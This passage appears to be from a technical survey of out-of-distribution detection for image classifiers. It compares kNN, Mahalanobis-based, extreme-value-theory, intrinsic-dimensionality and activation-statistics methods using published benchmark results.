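A monitor can also measure distance without class means and covariances. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every embedding to length one and score a new input by the Euclidean distance from its embedding to the k-th nearest training embedding. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on the embeddings' directions.

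The k-th distance gives a crude estimate of density. If the k-th nearest training embedding is at distance r from the new embedding, a ball of radius r around the new embedding holds k of the n training embeddings. Dividing the share k/n by the ball's volume gives the estimated density, so a large r means a low density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier would make from this estimate, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where normal inputs are scarce. Real OOD inputs may not be spread this way. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the dog embeddings were among the cat embeddings.

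Sun and colleagues were partly motivated by a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that each class's embeddings are normally distributed. With thousands of images per class, such a test will also reject normality when the departures are too small to matter, so it doesn't show how much the Gaussian assumption harms detection. Their detection results are more informative. For an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29.2% with kNN distance and 37.9% with Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD datasets, and kNN had the better average because Mahalanobis did very badly on the other two.

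On ImageNet, kNN averaged 54.7%, compared with 67.0% for MSP and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of kNN's advantage over MSP came from photos of textures, where it had 10.9% compared with MSP's 68.0%. On photos of plants and animals, and on one of the two sets of scenes, kNN did slightly worse than MSP. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together, lowered kNN's average to 38.5%.

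The kNN score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it assumes that a given change of angle matters equally in every direction. It also requires a choice of k. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The main drawback of kNN is the memory it needs. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score needs a thousand means and one matrix, about 6 million numbers, while kNN needs every training embedding, or more than 2 billion numbers. However, a random 1% of the training data was enough, giving an average FPR95 of 54.3% with k reduced to 10. kNN was also faster, taking 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full reference set and 7.0 with the 1% sample, compared with 35.8 for the Mahalanobis score in the same tests.

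### What heavy tails do to the Gaussian version

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class is normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on networks trained on ImageNet.

If a class's embeddings are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, their squared lengths should stay close to tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. There is a proven bound on how far they can stray from this value, so the widely varying lengths of SwinV2-B embeddings are evidence against normality.

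Müller and Hein also used quantile plots, which show where a distribution departs from normal. To make one, we subtract the class means from the embeddings, take the values along one direction, divide them by their standard deviation and sort them. We then plot each value against the value expected at the same rank in a normal sample. Normal data fall on a diagonal line. In a million normal values, for example, about 1,350 exceed 3, so the 1,350th largest should be close to 3. If it is 5, that point lies well above the line, and the distribution has a heavy upper tail. They plotted three directions for each of several networks and found heavy tails in the networks where the Mahalanobis score worked badly. Training as well as architecture seems to affect how heavy the tails are.

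One test of the assumption of equal covariances measured how much the variance of each class differs from the shared variance along a random direction. The typical relative difference was about 50% in SwinV2-B and about 22% in a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation.

Unequal class variances can distort the score. If two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 25 along some direction, their shared variance is 13. An input 5 units from the mean of the narrow class is five of that class's standard deviations away, but it adds only 25/13 = 1.9 to the score. An input 10 units from the mean of the wide class is two of that class's standard deviations away and adds 100/13 = 7.7. The monitor will therefore tend to flag ordinary members of the wide class before extreme outliers near the narrow one.

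Müller and Hein found signs of this in SwinV2-B. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal test images, the flagged images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. The same number of images picked at random would have come from a little over 900 classes.

The length of an embedding also directly affected its score. Müller and Hein multiplied the embeddings of OOD images by a constant and left those of normal images unchanged. The monitor flagged every OOD image when they doubled the embeddings, but accepted every one when they halved them or shrank them further, even to zero.

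A vector of zeros resembles no training image, but the monitor can still accept it. SwinV2-B's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so the average squared distance of a training embedding from its own class mean is 1,024, and the threshold has to be high enough to accept embeddings at that distance. If any class mean lies within that distance of the origin, the monitor will also accept everything close to the origin, even though ordinary embeddings may rarely occur there.

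A monitor also cannot simply flag short embeddings. Sun and colleagues found that OOD images had shorter embeddings than normal ones, as did other work they cite. But in the networks that Müller and Hein examined, natural OOD images often had longer embeddings than normal images, while noise tended to have shorter ones.

### Scaling every embedding to length one

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the scores, and leaves everything else the same. In SwinV2-B, this moved the quantile plots closer to the diagonal and reduced the typical difference between class variances and the shared variance from about 50% to 35%. The flagged normal images now came from 728 classes.

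The results below measure OOD detection, not error detection. The tested version of SwinV2-B misclassifies about 13% of normal ImageNet images, and the benchmark counts a monitor as correct when it accepts those images.

For this network, which was pretrained on a larger set of about 21,000 classes, the fix lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. NINCO is a set of OOD images with any that show ImageNet classes removed. This matters because most of the other OOD datasets in the benchmark contain such images. For the version of SwinV2-B without the extra pretraining, FPR95 fell less, from 63.3% to 52.2%.

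Müller and Hein compared many scores on 44 networks. The table gives the average FPR95 for some of them, where lower is better.

| Score | Five OOD datasets (%) | NINCO only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| kNN distance | 48.9 | 61.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length one | 38.9 | 43.2 |

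Scaling embeddings to length one lowered the five-dataset average for the Mahalanobis score by 7.6 points. One network, a contrastively trained ResNet-50, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average gain is still about 6.6 points.

Scaling also removed most of the benefit of subtracting a background distance. On NINCO, subtracting it improved the result by 4.6 points before scaling and worsened it by 0.3 points after. Perhaps both corrections partly address the same problem.

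Müller and Hein's kNN results are harder to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues. In Sun and colleagues' tests with contrastive training, kNN beat a Mahalanobis method that also scales embeddings to length one by about 25 points. In Müller and Hein's tests of a ResNet-50 trained in a similar way, kNN reached 47.0% and the scaled Mahalanobis method 44.5%. The two groups used different OOD datasets, and the ranking of the methods may depend on the datasets. On average, even MSP beat kNN on NINCO.

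Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the monitor accepted more than 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2, 5 with ConvNeXtV2 and 14 with a vision transformer based on CLIP. When the embeddings were scaled to length one, it failed no tests with any of the three models.

Three of the 44 networks did slightly worse on the five datasets after scaling. Two were large augreg transformers, whose average FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The lengths of their embeddings already varied little, so there was little to correct. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose average rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It improved on the near-OOD datasets but got worse on the others, possibly because length had helped to identify the images in them.

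The augreg networks also show that classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor works. Müller and Hein tested two transformers that had the same architecture and were fine-tuned from the same kind of pretrained network, but with different learning rates and augmentations. One classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly and the other 85.1%. With the plain Mahalanobis score, the first had an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO and the second had 69.8%. Scaling lowered the second figure only to 45.9%.

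*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the lengths of embeddings by a tunable amount, chosen using only normal data, and this did better than fixed scaling in most settings. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on Mahalanobis++ by also using how much an input's distances to the class means vary. These distances vary more for an input close to one class mean and far from the rest than for one about equally far from all of them.

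### Extreme embeddings inside the reference set

Heavy tails also mean that the reference set contains extreme embeddings, and an OOD input close to one of them can be mistaken for a normal input. With kNN and k = 1, a single stray training embedding is enough to cause this error. A larger k helps, but not if many stray embeddings lie in the same region.

In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) clip extreme values in the training embeddings. For each coordinate, they compute the mean over the training data and a chosen percentile of the absolute deviations from it. This percentile limits how far a training value can be from the mean, and they move any value beyond the limit back to it. With a mean of 2 and a limit of 3, for example, a training value of 11 becomes 5. They don't change the embeddings of new inputs.

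The method changes nearly all embeddings, although it is meant for extreme ones. If it clips 5% of the values in each of 2,048 coordinates, the average training embedding has about 102 values clipped. Flagging single coordinates has the same problem.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, clipping lowered kNN's FPR95 from 30.4% to 24.7% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photos. Liu and colleagues got their best results with NNGuide, which combines kNN with the classifier's confidence. Clipping lowered its average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 27.9% to 25.3%. The processing time for all five datasets rose by only 3 to 6 seconds. The gain was much smaller for SSD, a Mahalanobis method. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because clipping doesn't fit SSD's stronger assumptions about the shape of the data.

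They describe iNaturalist as near-OOD, but Müller and Hein group it with the datasets that lie farther away. Müller and Hein's plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of only 3.5% on iNaturalist with SwinV2-B. The improvement on iNaturalist may not carry over to harder datasets such as NINCO.

Clipping could also have a drawback that FPR95 does not measure. Some extreme training embeddings may each be the only example of a rare subpopulation of the kind Feldman describes. Pulling such an example towards the centre can leave new members of its group farther from the reference set. The monitor may then flag more of them, even while it still accepts 95% of normal inputs overall.

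## How does extreme value theory set a threshold in the tail?

Liu and colleagues clip the extreme embeddings in a reference set because they interfere with detection. In extreme value theory, these embeddings are the most useful data because they show how quickly normal inputs become rarer as distance grows. An engineer can use that rate to set a threshold that very few normal inputs will cross, even if the reference set is too small to show the threshold directly.

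Such thresholds are useful for monitors that run continuously. A monitor that checks 30 camera frames per second and wrongly flags 5% of normal frames raises 90 false alarms a minute. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes.

### Two simpler methods and where they stop

One simple method is to fit a normal distribution to the distances of ordinary inputs and use it to estimate the chance of exceeding any given distance. Suppose the distances average 15 and 5% of them exceed 20. A normal distribution fitted to these figures has a standard deviation of about 3.04, so a distance of 30 is almost five standard deviations above the mean. Under this fit, the chance of a distance of 30 or more is about one in 2.5 million. But the data lie mostly between 10 and 20, so they provide little evidence of how often distances reach 30. If the true tail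 is heavy, the fit can underestimate that chance by a factor of thousands, even if it is exactly right at 20.

The other simple method is to take a percentile of the observed distances, which needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. With 1,000 reference inputs, the threshold that 5% exceed is close to the 50th largest distance. But no percentile of these distances can give a threshold that only one in 10,000 inputs exceed. The chance that the next distance exceeds the largest of N independent distances is 1/(N + 1) on average, or about one in 1,000 here.

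*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) shows that several methods with formal guarantees, including conformal risk control, have the same limit. Conformal risk control uses a calibration set to bound an error rate without assuming a particular distribution. The paper studies classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, as in cancer screening, but the same mathematics applies to a monitor that must almost never flag a normal input. To get the error rate well below 1/N, we have to assume something about the tail.

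### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory supplies that assumption. It began in the cotton industry, where Leonard Tippett noticed that the strength of a thread depends on its weakest fibres. Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* that Tippett and the statistician R. A. Fisher later derived three limiting distributions for the extremes of independent samples. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, with a normal distribution as the limit.

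For setting thresholds, a later result is more useful. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published a version of it in 1974 and James Pickands another in 1975. Let D be the distance of a random normal input and u a high threshold. Under mild conditions, as u rises towards the largest value D can take, the distribution of the excess D − u among inputs beyond u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

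P(D > u + y | D > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far the excesses typically reach. The shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually falls like a power of the distance.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is negative, no distance can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

The peaks-over-threshold method turns the theorem into a procedure:

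1. Compute the distances of many normal inputs, preferably ones held out of training.
2. Choose a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile, and note the share p of distances beyond it.
3. Subtract u from those distances and fit σ and ξ to the results, usually by maximum likelihood.
4. Estimate the chance of exceeding any larger distance x as p(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. To allow a false alarm rate of q, set the monitor's threshold at u + (σ/ξ)((p/q)^ξ − 1), or at u + σ log(p/q) if ξ is zero.

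In the example, u is 20 and p is 0.05. Suppose the fit gives a scale of 2 and a shape of 0.2. The chance of exceeding 30 is then 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 10/2)^(−5) = 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This is nearly 4,000 times the probability under the normal distribution. The table shows how the probability changes when only the shape varies.

| Shape | Chance of exceeding 30 | Threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 |
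|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 27.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 32.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 44.7 |

The GPD is a natural candidate for the limit because it keeps its form when the threshold rises. If excesses over 20 follow a GPD with scale 2 and shape 0.2, then excesses over 30 also follow a GPD, with the same shape and a scale of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. We can therefore fit the shape where there are some data and use it farther out where there are none. The GPD also describes heavy tails well, since the average excess can grow with the threshold. In this example, it grows from 2.5 for distances beyond 20 to 5 for distances beyond 30.

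### What a few dozen excesses can tell us

The table shows that the threshold depends heavily on the shape, which is hard to estimate. For large samples, the standard error of the shape's maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. An ImageNet class has about 1,000 training images, so a 95th-percentile threshold leaves 50 excesses and a standard error of 0.17. An estimate of 0.2 is therefore compatible with a true shape from about −0.13 to 0.53. With the scale kept at 2, the chance of exceeding 30 could be anywhere from 0.00002 to 0.004. Errors in the scale partly offset errors in the shape, so the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller. With 5,000 excesses, the standard error falls to 0.017.

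Lowering u gives more excesses but may include distances from the bulk, which the GPD does not describe. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Rules of thumb give different numbers of excesses. For a class of 1,000 images, Gruffaz and colleagues' rule, the square root of the sample size, gives about 32. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) calls 1% often reasonable, which gives 10.

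The theorem also does not establish how quickly the tail approaches a GPD. Gruffaz and colleagues prove a bound on the error rate, but only by assuming fast convergence, which log-normal distributions lack. They describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario. They also assume that the tail isn't heavy, because a heavy tail could push the threshold too far out to be practical. This could be a problem for embeddings like those of SwinV2-B, in which Müller and Hein found heavy tails.

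Most results in extreme value theory assume independent data, and Sagar and colleagues warn that very small samples can make its approximations inaccurate. Video frames are not independent, because 10,000 consecutive frames may show only a few dozen different scenes. The excesses then contain less information than the same number of independent ones would, and false alarms will tend to come in runs.

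Engelke and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation can't check the extrapolation, since the region of interest holds hardly any data. If normal inputs are plentiful, an engineer can partly check it by fitting the GPD to 1,000 of them, setting a threshold for one false alarm in 10,000, and counting how many of another million cross it. If 400 cross instead of the expected 100 or so, the fitted tail is too light.

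### OpenMax and its successors

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) brought extreme value theory to deep image classifiers. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function, adds an "unknown" class, and uses distances to set that class's weight.

OpenMax was applied to AlexNet, an early image network trained on ImageNet. For each class, OpenMax averaged the logits of the training images that AlexNet classified correctly and measured how far each image's logits were from that average. It then fitted a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Fitting each class separately allows for differences in how widely the classes spread, which a single covariance matrix ignores.

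For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest logits and computes a Weibull probability for each from the image's distance to that class's average. It lowers each logit according to this probability, with less effect on lower-ranked classes, and adds the amount removed to the logit for "unknown". If the top logit is 10, its Weibull probability is 0.8 and the weight for the top class is 0.9, OpenMax removes 72% of the logit, leaving 2.8 for the class and adding 7.2 to "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest final probability, or if the winning class's probability is too low.

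The test set held 50,000 normal images, 15,000 images from 360 discarded ImageNet categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people generally can't recognise but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 4.3 percentage points more of the images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 12.3 points more than AlexNet with no rejection. Bendale and Boult also noticed that OpenMax often rejected normal images that AlexNet had misclassified, especially those showing several objects, but they did not measure how often.

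When the fit used more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more normal ones, and overall performance fell. OpenMax also tended to accept unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as a new kind of shark. Tuning the method required a sample of unknown images, which may not resemble later ones.

The Weibull probability is easy to misread because the distribution is fitted only to the farthest training images. If a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images and the fit uses the 20 farthest, about ten images lie beyond the distance at which the probability is 0.5. OpenMax therefore treats an image as half unknown at a distance that about 1% of the class's own images exceed. A Weibull distribution also can't have a power-law tail, so it may underestimate how many normal images lie very far out.

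Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, raise a related objection to the extreme value machine, a later method that models the distances from each training point to the nearest points in other classes. They argue that a GPD is the right model for the largest or smallest k values in a sample, while the extreme value machine uses the limit theorem for a single maximum. The same objection seems to apply to OpenMax.

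Their more serious complaint is that the extreme value machine gives a wide margin to a known class that lies far from all the others, even though the gap between two known classes contains no information about where an unknown class will appear. The machine will then classify any new class that appears inside that margin as the known one.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) dropped the class averages and distances in *MetaMax*, fitted the Weibull model directly to the logits, and reported better results than OpenMax. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) still uses the original method, applying it to industrial faults. It fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from each class average and rejects samples whose probability is too high.

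### A classifier with a guarantee

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a method that combines peaks over threshold with nearest-neighbour distances. SPADE scales every embedding to length one and measures the distance from each training embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class. For each class, it fits a GPD to the distances beyond a threshold. When the classifier assigns a new input to a class, SPADE measures the input's distance to its neighbours in that class and makes the classifier abstain if the distance is too extreme under that class's GPD.

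The guarantee for adversarial images follows from a geometric argument. Suppose someone alters a training photo of a cat until the network calls it a dog. Let A be the largest neighbour distance at which SPADE accepts an input as a dog, and let B be a distance that separates cats from dogs with high probability, say 99%. Assume the embedding is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing an image by ε moves its embedding by at most Kε.

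If SPADE accepts the altered photo, its embedding lies within A of a dog embedding. The original photo's embedding lies within Kε of the altered one, so it is within Kε + A of that dog. But cats and dogs are usually at least B apart, so Kε + A must be at least B, which gives

ε ≥ (B − A)/K.

For example, if B = 0.9, A = 0.5 and K = 20, and an attacker changes the photo by less than 0.02, then with 99% probability either the answer will stay the same or SPADE will abstain.

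The guarantee is useful only if B is larger than A and K isn't too large. Atienza and colleagues report a positive bound in their experiments, but for a deep network K can be so large that the bound rules out only tiny changes. The 99% refers to cats and dogs drawn at random, but an attacker can choose a cat whose embedding is already near those of the dogs, and that cat may need a much smaller change.

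For OOD inputs, the guarantee holds largely by definition, because Atienza and colleagues define an OOD input as one that is extreme relative to the training embeddings, and SPADE rejects inputs that are extreme in this sense. Li and colleagues' dogs, which overlapped with the cats, could count as in-distribution under this definition.

The table gives AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet. The first two OOD datasets are near-OOD, and the averages are simple means of the five published values.

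| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImages-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.5 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| kNN distance | 62.8 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 96.1 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| SPADE | 61.9 | 78.0 | 85.3 | 95.9 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.2 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

SPADE did slightly worse than plain kNN distance on four of the five datasets. A GPD probability always rises with distance, so with one GPD for all classes, SPADE would rank inputs in the tail almost exactly as kNN does. Only treating the classes separately could improve the ranking. Atienza and colleagues suggest that separate fits do more harm than good, because each uses 10 to 100 times less data. They rank SPADE above MSP, but only after combining AUROC with a second measure, the share of normal images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

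The choice of network had a larger effect. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and photos of textures as the OOD data, SPADE's AUROC was 80.5% for a VGG network, 92.0% for a ResNet and almost 100% for a vision transformer.

On slightly altered adversarial images, SPADE had the highest average AUROC, but it led kNN by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, and the attack was not designed to evade the monitor. A more practical advantage is that SPADE's performance on CIFAR-100 stayed stable with a small fraction of the training data, while kNN's fell sharply. Sun and colleagues found that kNN worked well with 1% of ImageNet, but they reduced k to suit the smaller sample.

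### Dimension from the nearest distances

Extreme value theory also applies to the lower tail of an input's distances to the reference embeddings, where its nearest neighbours lie. The spacing of these neighbours indicates how many dimensions the data fill nearby. Doubling the radius of a small ball around the input doubles the number of points inside if the data lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2^m if they fill m dimensions.

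Let F(r) be the chance that a random reference embedding lies within distance r of the input. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = Cr^m for small r, the LID is m. The LID need not be a whole number and is usually much smaller than the number of embedding dimensions, because real data tend to lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

To estimate LID, we take the k nearest neighbours, at distances r_1 to r_k, and treat r_k as a threshold. Among points within r_k, the chance of being within r is (r/r_k)^m, which has density m r^(m−1)/r_k^m. Apart from terms without m, the log-likelihood of the k distances is

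k log m + m Σ log(r_i/r_k).

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives the estimate

LID = −1 / ((1/k) Σ log(r_i/r_k)).

For neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.223 and 0. Their average is −0.305, so the estimate is about 3.3. The farthest neighbour only sets the threshold, so its logarithm is always zero. Leaving it out of the average would give an estimate of 2.2. The estimate is very rough with so few neighbours, because its relative standard error is about 1/√k for k neighbours. With 20 neighbours, that error is about 22%.

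The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimator is the counterpart of the Hill estimator, the standard way to measure a heavy upper tail. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest values in a sample by a threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios to estimate the tail's shape ξ. If distances near zero follow Cr^m, their reciprocals have a power-law upper tail with shape 1/m. Applying the Hill estimator to the reciprocals in the example gives 0.305, so the LID estimate is 1/0.305, or about 3.3.

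LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so distances of 5, 8 and 10 also give an estimate of 3.3. Adding 9 to each of the original distances gives 9.5, 9.8 and 10.0 and raises the estimate to 42. This pattern occurs when an input is isolated, with all its neighbours at almost the same distance.

Vignotto and Engelke built a test for unknown classes on this idea. If the training data surround a new input, the shape for its negated distances should be about −1 divided by the number of dimensions. If there is a gap around the input, the estimated shape approaches zero as the training set grows. But in 768 dimensions, the shape for a surrounded input is about −0.0013, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Engelke and colleagues note that in practice the intrinsic dimension, which is lower, determines the value. This makes the test more plausible for embeddings.

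Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used LID to detect adversarial images. They reasoned that an attack can change every pixel independently, so it tends to push an image off the surface where normal images lie. The altered image's neighbours then come from several parts of the data, which raises its LID. In one illustration, two points had the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but their LIDs were about 1.5 and 4.4.

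They computed LID at every layer, using 20 or 30 neighbours from batches of 100 images. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones. Against the strongest of five attacks, its AUROC was between 97.6% and 99.2% on three datasets, compared with 90.7% to 95.4% for a combination of two earlier scores. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 82% for two of the weaker attacks.

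These figures do not measure how well LID finds ordinary errors, because Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the network misclassified before the attack and trained their detector on examples of attacks. The detector did carry over to other attacks to some extent. When trained on the simplest attack, it reached between 82% and 93% on the other four.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and found that the lower bound in particular rises with the size of the perturbation. This helps explain why LID detects large displacements, but it gives less reason to expect LID to detect attacks that barely move the embedding.

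### A rare distance is not a probable failure

Even a perfect tail model gives only the chance that a normal input lies at least a certain distance away. To calculate the chance that a flagged input is OOD, we also need to know how common OOD inputs are and what fraction of them cross the threshold.

Suppose a threshold flags one in 10,000 normal inputs and half of all OOD inputs. Among a million inputs, it will flag about 100 normal ones. If 1,000 of the million are OOD, it will also flag 500 of those, so 83% of flagged inputs will be OOD. If only ten are OOD, it will flag five of them, and the share drops to about 5%. The tail model is equally accurate in both cases. Atienza and colleagues call SPADE's output the probability that an input is OOD, but SPADE computes it from normal data alone, so it can't account for how common OOD inputs are.

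Estimating the chance of failure also requires the model's error rate among inputs at that distance, which depends on the task and can't be derived from the distances. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* avoids this problem by fitting a GPD to a network's errors instead of to distances. The fit describes how large the errors can get, but not which inputs will produce them. The shape parameter should be negative because such errors usually have an upper limit, but standard estimators often return a positive value, so the paper introduces a new estimator. For a classifier, the most direct approach is to collect labelled inputs, group them by distance and count the errors in each group, as Ievtushenko and colleagues did for their vulnerability detectors. But the farthest group, where the GPD is most useful, will have the fewest labels.

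## What do moments and divergences show that distance does not?

Distance does not show whether an embedding is far from the reference data because many coordinates are slightly stretched or because one has an extreme value. In the idealised 768-dimensional example, stretching every coordinate of a typical embedding by 6% moves it to the 99th percentile of distance. Setting a single coordinate to 9.7 and leaving the others unchanged moves it to the same distance.

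Maxima, variances, correlations and higher moments describe this kind of difference. They can help a monitor decide whether to flag a single input, and across a batch they can reveal a change too small to notice in any one input.

### Clipping outsized activations

An activation is the output of one unit in a network, and an embedding is a list of activations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every unit in the embedding has nearly the same average activation on normal images, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). On out-of-distribution images, the averages vary much more from unit to unit, and some are sharply positive. A few very large activations can produce a large logit and a confident answer.

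*ReAct* (2021) reduces this effect by replacing every activation above a limit c with c. The limit is a percentile of the activations on normal data, such as the 90th. The last layer then computes logits from the clipped embedding, and the monitor computes a confidence score from them.

Suppose an embedding has four activations, and the top logit is their sum. A normal image with activations of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 has a logit of 6, and so does an OOD image with activations of 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 and 0.5. If ReAct clips activations at 2, the normal image's logit stays at 6, while the OOD image's logit falls to 3. ReAct clips the new input's activations and doesn't measure its distance from anything, whereas Liu and colleagues clip only the reference embeddings.

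How much this helps depends on the network. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared ReAct with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits and tends to be higher for normal inputs. With a ResNet-50 and five sets of OOD images, the average FPR95 was 34.6% for ReAct and 59.1% for the energy score. With ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, the averages were 51.6% and 50.3%.

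One possible reason is that ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages computed from the training images and can distort the activations of OOD images. ConvNeXt-B normalises each input separately. But Swin-B does too, and ReAct still improved on the energy score with that model (59.4% compared with 78.5%), so the type of normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

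### Correlations between channels

Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, and each channel has one activation for every position in the image. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) measure which channels are active in the same places. For each pair of channels, they multiply the two activations at every position and add up the products. The table of these sums is called a Gram matrix.

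If two channels both have activations 3, 0, 3, 0 across four positions, the sum of their products is 18. If the second channel has 0, 3, 0, 3 instead, the sum is 0. Each channel's mean, variance and maximum are the same in both cases, so only the Gram matrix differs.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a higher-order version that raises activations to the power p before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of each sum. This gives more weight to large activations. For example, a channel with activations 1, 1, 1, 1 and one with 2, 0, 0, 0 both give 4 at order one when each is multiplied by itself and summed. At order two, they give 2 and 4, because the calculation uses fourth powers, as kurtosis does.

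Sastry and Oore score an image by comparing each entry of its Gram matrices with the smallest and largest values that entry took on training images of the class the network predicts for the new image. The score adds up how far the entries fall outside these ranges over all layers, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on normal data. Unlike the smallest Mahalanobis distance over all classes, this score depends on the predicted class, so it can be high for an image whose activations don't fit that class, even if they would fit another.

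The method needs a threshold on the total because some entries will fall outside their ranges even for ordinary images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a new normal image has about a 2 in 5,001 chance of falling outside the range of any one entry. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs (counting each channel with itself), so on average about 53 entries will be out of range.

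Sastry and Oore report that the method generally matches or beats earlier ones on images far from the training distribution. It does much worse on new classes that resemble the training data.

### Extremes at every layer

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from 2024 that combines a kNN distance with the extreme values inside the network. The method records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, so a network with 20 such layers gives 40 numbers per image. It transforms these numbers to make their distributions more symmetric, scales them to variance 1, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from their training average. This step models the extreme values with a normal distribution rather than with extreme value theory.

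Rajasekaran and colleagues add 1 to the variance along every axis before inverting the covariance matrix, which stops axes with little variance from dominating the distance. The final score adds the log-density from this step to a log-score from the kNN distance. The kNN part uses embeddings scaled to length one, which removes their magnitude. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the extremes restore some of that information.

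The table gives average AUROC, using a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. "Extremes" is the Mahalanobis distance computed on extreme values alone.

| Normal data | OOD data | Gram | Extremes | kNN | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 66.5 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 88.8 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 51.4 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
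| CIFAR-100 | far | 70.1 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet | near | 68.3 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet | far | 94.0 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

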